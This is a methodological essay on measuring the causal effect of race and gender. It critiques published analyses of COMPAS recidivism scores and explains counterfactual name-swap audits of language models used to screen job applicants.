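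Epidemiologists call a version of this procedure standardization. Kenah applies it to 1,314 women in Newcastle upon Tyne, whom researchers asked about smoking in the early 1970s and followed up 20 years later. By then 24% of the smokers and 31% of the nonsmokers had died. But the smokers were younger, and they had the higher death rate within each of two age groups, though only barely among women over 65. Applying the age-specific rates to all 1,314 women gives a death rate of 30.6% if they had all smoked and 25.6% if none had, an effect of 5 percentage points. Applying them only to the smokers gives 23.9% and 18.2%, an effect of nearly 6 points. These two effects correspond to FACE and FACT, and a reader can interpret both without knowing the baseline death rate.

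The method also works for a trained model whose inner workings are hidden. *A note on two novel easy-to-interpret feature effect measures* computes odds ratios from a classifier's average predictions when a feature is set to 1 and when it is set to 0.

Predicting twice solves only the problem of units. It still needs the same assumptions about confounders and overlap, and a bad model still gives bad predictions. The census data has no female counterparts for the husbands, and neither predicting twice nor the doubly robust formula can make up for that.

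Khademi and colleagues could have run this calculation on their own regressions. No one else can run it from the published coefficients alone, because the result depends on the baseline rate for each kind of person in the data.

### The case for odds ratios

Karlson and Jann want to bring odds ratios back into sociology, where researchers have been replacing them with differences in probability. Sociologists who study inequality often care about relative chances, and a difference in probability depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

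Suppose one employer contacts 50% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, and another contacts 6% of men and 1% of women. The gap is 5 points at both, but the second employer contacts women at only one-sixth the rate of men. The odds ratios, 0.82 and 0.16, reflect this difference. A ratio of probabilities would too, but the disparity can then look large or small depending on whether one counts the applicants contacted or those ignored. The odds ratio becomes its reciprocal when the outcome is relabeled, as Colnet and colleagues point out, so 0.16 becomes 6.3.

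Odds ratios also stay the same under a kind of sampling that distorts the alternative measures. Suppose an investigator keeps every refused application at the bank with strong and weak files but only a tenth of the approved ones. The men's sample has 300 refusals and 70 approvals, and the women's has 700 refusals and 30 approvals. The refusal rates and the odds of refusal in this sample are far too high, but the odds ratio is (700/30)/(300/70), which is still 5.4. *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models* generally prefers average differences in probability but makes an exception for this design, which medical researchers call a case–control study.

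Karlson and Jann recommend the marginal odds ratio, which keeps the relative interpretation and doesn't change when a researcher adds an irrelevant control. They accept that the conditional odds ratio is equally valid and that the choice depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how a bank treats its applicants as a whole needs a marginal figure. A woman with a strong file who claims the bank would have treated a similar man differently is closer to asking about the conditional one. She would still need to know how often the bank refuses men with strong files, because an odds ratio of 9 can mean a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 50% or from 0.1% to 0.9%.

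## The estimated effect of race on COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool made by Northpointe, now called equivant. American courts, jails and probation offices use it to score people's risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter the jail answer a questionnaire. The software uses their answers and other information to compute scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offense, of a violent offense and of missing a court date. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. COMPAS is still used elsewhere, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines its accuracy at a jail in New Mexico.

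In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, matched them to public criminal records and published the data. Most of the debate about race and COMPAS uses these data. They list each defendant's race as the sheriff's office recorded it, which may differ from the race the defendant would have reported.

### How ProPublica arrived at "45 percent more likely"

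ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. It models whether a defendant got a medium or high score for general recidivism, rather than a low one, based on race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants compared with white ones is 0.477, an odds ratio of 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, and wrote in its main story that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

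ProPublica's 45% figure compares probabilities rather than odds, so it avoids the mistake that journalists made about heart patients in 1999. Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* reruns the regression and shows how to convert the odds to probabilities. Its baseline is the regression's constant, −1.526, which is the log odds of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and had no new arrest. His probability of a higher score is 17.9%. Multiplying his odds by 1.61 raises that probability to 26.0%, which is 1.45 times as high.

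That ratio holds only for this kind of defendant. The model predicts 62% for a white man of the same age with five prior offenses and a new arrest, and 73% for a similar Black man. The Black man is 17% more likely to get a higher score, although the gap has grown from 8 percentage points to about 10. For violent recidivism, ProPublica's coefficient is 0.659, and its headline figure of 77% again applies to the defendant with the lowest-risk record in that age band, whose chance of a medium or high score is 9.6% if he is white and 17.0% if he is Black.

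The choice of control variables is a bigger problem. A new arrest comes after the score, so it can't have influenced the score. By controlling for new arrests, ProPublica compared people with the same later record, which resembles equalized odds more than a causal effect. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, Black defendants who avoid a new arrest will tend to have done less that could lead to one than white defendants who avoid one. Comparing the two groups could then understate the effect of race on the score.

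The arrest data also contain an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to those with one. People scored near the end of the period therefore stayed in the files only if police had arrested them again.

### Four matching estimates

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, estimated FACT for being Black using 3,373 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's file on violent recidivism. They used the same four matching methods as the 2019 paper. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors, and the last column gives the largest amount of hidden bias, Γ, to which they call each estimate robust.

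| Matching method | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value | "Robust" up to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 0.734 | 2.08 (1.26 to 3.46) | 0.004 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbor with caliper | 0.251 | 1.29 (0.83 to 1.99) | 0.257 | 7.5 |
| Mahalanobis within caliper | 0.331 | 1.39 (0.79 to 2.47) | 0.253 | 8 |
| Full matching | 0.624 | 1.87 (1.21 to 2.89) | 0.005 | 5.5 |

Khademi and Honavar conclude that they have "strong evidence" of racial bias. All four coefficients are positive, but two are compatible with no effect. For the white defendant with a 9.6% chance of a higher score, the smallest odds ratio would raise that chance to 12% and the largest to 18%.

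The paper speculates that the caliper, the limit on how different two matched people may be, discarded data points needed to reject a zero effect. The paper's sample counts don't support this. Every method kept the same 1,893 Black defendants, and the two caliper methods used more white defendants (910 and 852) than plain nearest-neighbor matching did (780). Nearest-neighbor matching with a caliper is also about as precise as full matching, with a standard error of 0.222 against 0.223. Its estimate was not statistically significant because its coefficient is less than half as large as full matching's.

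I would give the full matching estimate of 1.87 more weight than the two null results, because full matching used 1,447 white defendants and left almost no difference between the groups' propensity scores. These data are also much easier to match than the census data, since the groups' average scores were only 0.58 standard deviations apart before matching. But the estimate is imprecise, and it isn't independent confirmation of ProPublica's finding. ProPublica's regression used nearly the same people and gave 0.659, with half the standard error.

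The sensitivity thresholds don't strengthen these results. As with the New York estimates, a threshold has no clear meaning for the two results that were not significant. For full matching, the lower end of the interval is an odds ratio of 1.21, so an unrecorded trait that changed the odds of being Black by about a fifth and largely determined the score would be enough to make the result insignificant. A trait of that strength is easy to imagine, because the questionnaire asks about schooling and work, which ProPublica's files don't contain.

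### A score "12% to 19% higher"

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used a much larger file of 60,789 observations and compared Black people with everyone else. They estimated FACE at 0.190 and FACT at 0.124, 0.159 and 0.176 with three matching methods. A causal forest, which averages many decision trees built to estimate how an effect varies among people, gave 0.124. Every estimate is at least seven standard errors from zero. They interpret this to mean that the average Black person gets a risk score 12% to 19% higher than an otherwise similar person.

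Whether this is right depends on what the regression predicted. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe FACE and FACT as logistic regressions on high and low risk, but they also name the score from 1 to 10 as their variable of interest. They define high risk as a score of 6 or more in the main text and 5 or more in the appendix. The number 0.19 could therefore mean three different things, which the standard error helps to tell apart. The last column gives the approximate standard error expected from each kind of regression with this many observations, 44.5% of them on Black people.

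| If the outcome is | 0.19 means | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| the log odds of high risk | odds 21% higher, a gap of at most 5 points | at least 0.016 |
| the probability of high risk | a gap of 19 percentage points | about 0.004 or less |
| the score from 1 to 10 | a fifth of one point | about 0.021 or less |

The reported standard error for FACE is 0.0148. That is slightly too small for the first reading and several times too large for the second. It fits the third if the control variables explain about half of the variation in scores, which is plausible. The most likely meaning is therefore that Black people scored between 0.12 and 0.19 of a point higher. That is 3.5% to 5% of the average score of 3.58, whereas a 19% difference would be 0.68 of a point. The percentages would be roughly right if the outcome were the logarithm of the score, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai don't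 mention taking one.

There are more serious doubts about the control variables. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they control for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Their table of variables lists sex, birth year, marital status, language, the year and type of assessment, the agency, and legal and custody status. It does not include the number of prior arrests, the charge, income or neighborhood. Legal status records whether someone is awaiting trial or has violated probation, which is at best weak evidence of a criminal record. Black defendants in the Broward data have more prior offenses on average, so if criminal history is a legitimate basis for the score, omitting it probably makes the estimate too high.

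The table also includes the recommended supervision level, from 1 to 4, which probably lowers the estimated effect because it comes from the scores. Northpointe explains in a product description that its scale for the risk of missing court also calculates a "Recommended Supervision Level". DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, also treats supervision levels as recommendations that COMPAS produces. It found new-arrest rates of 17.5% among people recommended for minimum supervision and 32.3% among those recommended for medium.

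Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome hides part of the effect. Suppose a tool gives every Black defendant exactly one point more than a similar white one. White scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and Black scores from 2 to 10, and everyone with 6 or more gets closer supervision. Among people with less supervision, the white average is 3 and the Black average is 3.5. Among those with closer supervision, the averages are 7.5 and 8. Adjusting for supervision would therefore give an estimated effect of half a point. With four levels of supervision instead of two, the estimate would shrink further.

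These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the published results don't show which is larger. The sign of the effect also seems to depend on the controls. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Hispanic people score 0.05 to 0.20 higher than others, but in ProPublica's regression, which controls for prior offenses, Hispanic defendants had lower odds of a medium or high general score than white defendants (coefficient −0.428).

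The number of observations is also misleading because the file contains three scores for each of about 20,000 assessments, one for general recidivism, one for violence and one for missed court dates. A person's three scores are related, so treating them as scores of different people makes the standard errors too small. Correcting this alone would not make the estimates insignificant, because the standard errors would grow only by a factor of 1.7 even if the three scores carried no more information than one.

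Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that algorithms like COMPAS amplify the bias in their training data. They trained a logistic regression on the same file. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the file consists of scores that COMPAS had already given, so the model was learning to imitate COMPAS, and the comparison doesn't show whether COMPAS amplified bias in its own training data. A classifier that gives each person the more probable label also tends to exaggerate differences. If 60% of one kind of defendant and 40% of another are high risk, it will label all of the first kind high risk and none of the second.

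### An effect of race on a tool that does not use race

According to equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*, race is not used to calculate COMPAS risk scores. If so, changing only the race in a defendant's file would not change the score. The version of FACE that holds the rest of the file fixed would then be exactly zero, as would the effect on each defendant. Race would also add no explanatory power to a regression that included all of the tool's inputs in the right form.

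The published estimates are positive because their control variables are not the tool's inputs. Let X be the inputs that the researchers have, W the ones they lack, and f(X, W) the score. Among people with X = x, the comparison between Black and white defendants measures

$$\sum_w f(x,w)\,\big[P(W=w \mid A=1, X=x) - P(W=w \mid A=0, X=x)\big]$$

When a tool doesn't use race, the estimated effect of race on its scores measures how much the inputs missing from the researchers' data differ between the groups, weighted by how much each input affects the score. Suppose a tool gives young defendants with a prior arrest a high score only if they have no job, and researchers know everyone's age and arrests but not their employment. If 40% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants with that age and arrest record are out of work, the researchers will find a gap of 20 percentage points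 in the rate of high scores, even though changing a defendant's recorded race would change none of the scores.

One interpretation of such a gap is that the missing inputs act as proxies for race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote a COMPAS question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If employers discriminate, Black defendants will more often answer that it is hard, and the tool will pass on part of that discrimination. On this view, Black defendants really do get higher scores than white defendants of the same age with the same record.

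The other possible explanation for the gap is that the researchers measured age and criminal history badly. The regression would then attribute to race the effects of those variables that its crude measures miss. The gap could appear even if no proxy for race influenced the score, and it would disappear with better data.

Rudin and colleagues make a strong case that the second problem affects ProPublica's result. According to the maker's guide for practitioners, the violence score is a weighted sum of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for violence, noncompliance, and education and work. If age entered the score this way, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no record, would lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the unrounded scores against age and found a bent line that is steepest for the young.

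ProPublica put everyone under 25 in one age group. In the reconstructed formula, the age part of the violence score falls by 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, as much as it does between 24 and 39. If the Black defendants under 25 are younger on average than the white ones, ProPublica's regression will count some of the effect of age as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues report that race is correlated with both age and criminal history in these data. They also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

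They then subtracted the age part and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. Including race reduced the prediction error by only 2% to 3%, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

A small gain in accuracy can conceal a substantial gap, however. In their linear model of the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. If race were a single variable that split the defendants evenly, this would correspond to a gap of about

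$$\sqrt{\frac{0.573^2 - 0.562^2}{0.25}} \approx 0.22$$

where 0.25 is the variance of such a variable. In the reconstructed formula, a defendant under 33 would have to be four years younger to score 0.22 higher. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that Rudin and colleagues' results leave room for a gap that a defendant would care about. Their criticism of ProPublica's age bands stands either way.

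Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction also does not rule out the proxy explanation, because they lacked so many inputs. The questionnaire has 137 items, but as equivant pointed out in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them assess people's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues list the subscales that do enter it and how many of those subscales' items they could compute.

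| Subscale | Items available | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | general score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | violence score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | violence score |
| Education and work | 0 of 12 | both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | general score |

The available data included 11 of the 26 items behind the violence score and 4 of the 26 behind the general score. The criminal-history items explained little of the variation in scores that remained after accounting for age, so the missing items may explain much of it. The missing items are the ones most likely to be related to race through poverty, schooling and work.

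Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company, and Rudin and colleagues quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide an informal description and said that details of how the variables are transformed did not belong in a guide for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues inferred that age may well enter nonlinearly. The company also said that the tool counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, criminal history had a somewhat clearer relation to the score.

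The exchange weakens every estimate in this section, since other researchers also had to guess which variables the tool uses and in what form. The company could remove much of this uncertainty by releasing the full inputs for the Broward defendants. Researchers could then measure separately how much age, arrests, and questions about work and money contribute to the racial gap.

As with police stops, whether the part that comes from work and money is an effect of race depends on when we imagine changing a defendant's race. A change at birth could alter the defendant's schooling, jobs and arrests, and therefore the score. None of the published estimates measures this total effect, because they all adjust for factors that race may influence. ProPublica adjusted for prior offenses, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted for marital and legal status.

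### The score and the arrest it predicts

COMPAS scores predict new arrests. Race can affect the score, the chance of a new arrest, or both, so an estimate of its effect on one is not an estimate of its effect on the other. ProPublica's two-year file shows how different the racial gaps in scores and in new arrests can be, although a cutoff error in the file makes new arrests look more common than they were.

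| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |

The last row was ProPublica's main evidence of bias. Northpointe and others, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, used the two rows above it to defend the tool, arguing that a given score corresponds to a similar chance of a new arrest for both groups.

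Where those chances differ, Black defendants have the higher chance. In a model that also accounts for timing, ProPublica found that among defendants with low scores, Black defendants were rearrested at a rate about 32% higher than white defendants. Among those with high scores, the difference was about 9%.

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how long Black and white defendants in the same risk group went without a new arrest. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the race labels within each group. They found no significant difference at first, but one emerged in the low-risk group after about nine months and remained when they compared people with identical scores.

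Han and colleagues assume that race itself does not make anyone reoffend sooner, given the score and the person's circumstances. They therefore attribute the gap to factors the score does not capture, and suggest these may include housing, employment and social support.

A Black defendant can get a higher score than a white defendant of the same age with the same number of prior offenses, and still be more likely to be arrested again than a white defendant with the same score. Someone who treated arrests as an accurate record of crime would conclude from this difference in arrests that the low scores understate Black defendants' risk.

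But arrests also depend on the police. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of Americans who use illegal drugs and 29% of those arrested for drug offenses. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, being Black raises both the number of prior arrests that go into the score and the chance of the new arrest that the score predicts. Race could then have a large total effect on a tool's scores even if the tool predicted arrests perfectly.

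Cofone and Khern-am-nuai overlook this distinction when they interpret their estimates. They first describe the 12% to 19% as a difference in risk scores, but later define it as the gap between the recidivism rates of similar Black and white people. They then compare it with an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention from another study, and treat the similarity as a strong indication that biased arrests are the source of the bias. But their regressions predict scores, and the variables they list include no new arrests. The three numbers describe different things (a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale, the chance of an arrest and the chance of being held in jail), so the similarity between two of them is no evidence about the police.

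## Experiments that change the attribute an algorithm sees

The researchers who studied COMPAS had only the scores that the tool had already produced. But someone who can run an algorithm on new cases can submit the same case twice, changing only the protected attribute, and so observe both potential outcomes.

Write f(a, x) for the algorithm's output when the attribute is a and the rest of the file is x. The direct effect of the input is the average difference over n files:

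$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[f(1, x_i) - f(0, x_i)\big]$$

If the output varies from run to run, f is the probability of a "yes", and the researcher can estimate it by submitting each version many times.

As with race in COMPAS, this effect is zero if the algorithm never receives the attribute or a signal of it, because changing the attribute then leaves the algorithm's input the same. Suppose a program rejects all applicants with a career break of more than a year and interviews the others if they pass a skills test. Of 1,000 women, 300 have had such a break, compared with 100 of 1,000 men, and half of the remaining applicants of each gender pass the test. The program interviews 350 women and 450 men, a raw gap of 10 percentage points, but changing the gender in all 2,000 files would not change any decision.

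A researcher who counted career breaks as part of the attribute would change them too, and would find an effect.

### A hiring experiment step by step

Many recent experiments of this kind test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), about one in four organizations uses automation or AI in hiring, and many hiring managers use language models to grade résumés. These models have no separate field for gender or race, so researchers have to signal the attribute in the text.

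Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large employers:

1. They took about 6,000 entry-level job postings in the United States and built four applicant profiles for each, with schools, grades and past jobs.
2. They made two copies of each profile. One got a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, both drawn at random from lists that earlier experiments had used.
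3. They submitted each copy separately, with an instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, to zero.
5. They subtracted the share of "yes" answers for Black names from the share for White names.

This gave 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White name got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. Both names got the same answer in the rest. The effect is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

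The 95% interval is narrow, from 1.8 to 2.4 points, because the applicants in a pair differ only in name. If the Black and White names had belonged to unrelated applicants, and the model had approved half of them, the margin of error would have been about 0.9 points instead of 0.3. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with applications for teaching jobs, which found moderate race and gender disparities. Knowledge at Wharton's article on this line of research, *How to detect bias in large language models*, reports that the usual comparison of selection rates had been too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

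The experiment also shows how often opposite effects cancel. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favored Black names by 3.0 percentage points on average. But its answers differed in 3,643 pairs (15%), favoring the Black name in about 2,180 and the White name in about 1,460. A bank's records would give only a lower limit for such counts.

### Scoring the log odds of "yes"

Some researchers use the probability of an answer as the outcome, which gives more detail than the answer alone. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so a researcher with access to these probabilities can see how close a "no" was to a "yes".

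Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied this to Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 decision questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, in which "yes" always favoured the person concerned. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial categories gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt they computed the log odds of Claude answering "yes" rather than "no". Their "discrimination score" for a group is the average difference in log odds between that group and the baseline, a 60-year-old white man. The score was positive for women, non-binary people and non-white people, and negative for people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when a name conveyed them than when the prompt stated them.

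Tamkin and colleagues chose log odds because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Someone with a 95% chance of a "yes" can gain at most 5 percentage points, so a difference in probabilities would hide a strong preference. A discrimination score of +1 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

The drawback is that a score can be far from zero when almost no decision changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. But the log odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that few were near the point where the answer changes. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording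 did. An employer who used only the answers would barely notice this bias, but one who ranked candidates by probability might.

### Which group the models favor

Newer models have mostly continued to favor women and Black applicants in hiring decisions, but not in every experiment or for every outcome.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Because the researchers assigned these attributes at random, they could use a logistic regression to estimate the weight of each one, alongside those of education and experience.

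In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to estimate salaries. They completed each of 2,484 anonymized résumés in 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training.

| | Outcome | Gender | Race |
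|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, models released from 2024 on | "Yes" to a phone interview | 10 of 12 models favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points | 9 of 13 models favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 models trained to follow instructions | Choice between two equally qualified candidates | Women 53%, men 47% | Black candidates 52%, White candidates 48% |
| Keita and colleagues, 5 models in two roles | Estimated salary | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher | Differed by model |

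The percentages for Wang and colleagues are conversions of their coefficients, 0.119 for women and 0.079 for Black candidates. An advantage of 53% to 47% is about what a candidate would gain from one more year of education. Disabled candidates were at a disadvantage of about 48% to 52%. For comparison, a review of 169 experiments on human employers found that Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones.

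The salary result is consistent with the other two, since *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found both patterns in one experiment. The models it tested rated women as more qualified than men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to an otherwise identical man. An auditor could therefore conclude that the models favored women or that they favored men, depending on whether the audit recorded only hiring decisions or only salaries.

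Other experiments on the same kind of outcome have conflicting results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage in an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and gender. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* covers models that retrieve matching résumés instead of answering questions about them. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how large the advantage was.

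Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between the 2023 and 2024 models, and suggest that changes in alignment, the training that adapts a model to human preferences, were responsible. But they tested only one 2023 model, GPT-3.5, which favored men by 1.9 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The two tests gave the model different tasks and may have used different versions of it. The task can evidently change the direction of the effect, so a comparison of generations needs more than one old model.

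Wang and colleagues have better evidence about alignment because they compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions. The coefficient for women was 396% higher after alignment, and the one for Black candidates was 413% higher. These figures overstate the change because every coefficient in a logistic regression grows when choices become less random. The models hardly responded to qualifications before alignment, and alignment also raised the coefficients on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to those coefficients, the ones for being a woman or Black grew by roughly 10% to 50%, and the penalty for disability shrank by at least a quarter.

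### What else changes with the name

Besides race or gender, a name can indicate education, income and citizenship, according to research that Keita and colleagues cite. It can also suggest a person's age, because first names go in and out of fashion. If a model responds to a name because it suggests poverty, the experiment will count this as an effect of race. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the name stands for race as a whole.

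Using many names at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result, as a single actress may have in the 1999 catheterization experiment. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Stating the attribute outright, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the ambiguity of names, but few applicants write their race on a résumé.

A model can also fail to recognize the group that a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in 504 of their résumé versions. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but recognized only 8% of the White versions as White. For most of the rest, they answered that they could not tell. So comparing the Black and White versions in this experiment is closer to comparing résumés that reveal a race with résumés that don't.

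The salary gap between men and women has a similar complication, because the versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. Men got adjectives such as "decisive" and women got adjectives such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of the other changes by crossing them on 300 résumés, so that some men's names appeared with the women's wording and some women's names with the men's. The table gives the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary for the original female versions.

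| | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of the men's wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the men's advantage came entirely from wording that a woman could use in her own résumé. The name, title and pronouns mattered for the other three models, though in the role of senior expert they had a significant effect only for Llama.

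Yang and colleagues think the difficulty is more general, because any edit to a text also changes its surface form. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing the gender. They also reran the questions written by Tamkin and colleagues on a larger Llama model. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tested, including this one, altered the model's output significantly more than a rewording of the same length.

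This is a serious objection to counting changed answers, but a weaker one to an average effect. Yang and colleagues tested how much the output changed on these questions, ignoring the direction. Suppose that making the applicant Black raised the log odds by 1 on all 70 questions, while rewording raised them by 1 on 35 questions and lowered them by 1 on the other 35. The two edits would change the output by the same amount, but the average effect would be 1 for race and 0 for rewording. FACE is an average, so their result does not show that the increase of 1.00 was noise, but it does make a different answer for one applicant poor evidence that race made the difference. Many of the 1,460 pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B favored the White name may reflect this general sensitivity to wording.

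### Test prompts and real hiring

The size of an effect also depends on the wording of the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues found larger effects when they rewrote their questions in emotional language. When they told the model that discrimination was illegal, or to ignore demographic information, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, while the decisions stayed highly correlated with the original ones.

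Such instructions may not work in practice. Keita and colleagues report that simple anti-bias prompts failed when Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic hiring context, and that interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates.

An estimate therefore applies to a model together with a prompt, so an auditor examining a particular employer needs that employer's prompt. Gao and colleagues' prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, whereas a real recruiter would probably include the job's requirements. Résumé length matters too. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when the researchers cut résumés down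 to a name and a job title.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that tests using one-word answers also can't detect differences in the longer replies people use these models for, where a model might give a man and a woman different advice. They found that standard reinforcement learning, a common part of alignment, improved replies overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

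The average effect over many cases can be small even when the effect is large in cases where the decision is uncertain. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch and found that the models answered many questions with a near-certain "yes" or "no" regardless of who the person was. Among the remaining questions, writing "female" instead of "male" raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of a "yes" in Dutch by about 10.6%.

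Effects can also differ between jobs. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women grew with an occupation's wage. Their coefficients imply an advantage of roughly 0.07 in log odds for jobs two standard deviations below the average wage and 0.17 for jobs two standard deviations above it. Each model made only 400 choices per occupation, about half of them between a man and a woman. The margin of error for one model in one occupation is therefore at least 0.28, more than twice the average effect. A model could strongly favor men for some jobs without anyone being able to tell from these data. With an algorithm, researchers can solve this by submitting more cases for those jobs.

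### Experiments and recorded data compared

These experiments don't need the assumptions that caused the most trouble for the estimates from census, police and court records. Nothing can confound the attribute, because the researcher sets it. Overlap is not a problem either, because the researcher can write a file for a woman with any history found among the men, although a result for a file that no real applicant would submit is of little use. If the researcher submits each file separately, one applicant's attribute can't affect another's result, but it can when a model compares candidates directly, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues or in a tool that ranks all applicants for a job.

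The researcher still has to assume that the signal represents the attribute, and to choose which files to average over. Those files may differ from the files of real applicants. Keita and colleagues, for example, used résumés that appear to come from a résumé-building website, and regard them as realistic stand-ins for actual applications.

The experiments also measure only the model's output, but in many companies a person makes the final decision. TechRepublic reports research in which recruiters followed an AI's biased recommendations 90% of the time. If recruiters elsewhere follow such recommendations less often, or correct only some biases, the effect of an applicant's race on getting the job will differ from its effect on the model's output.

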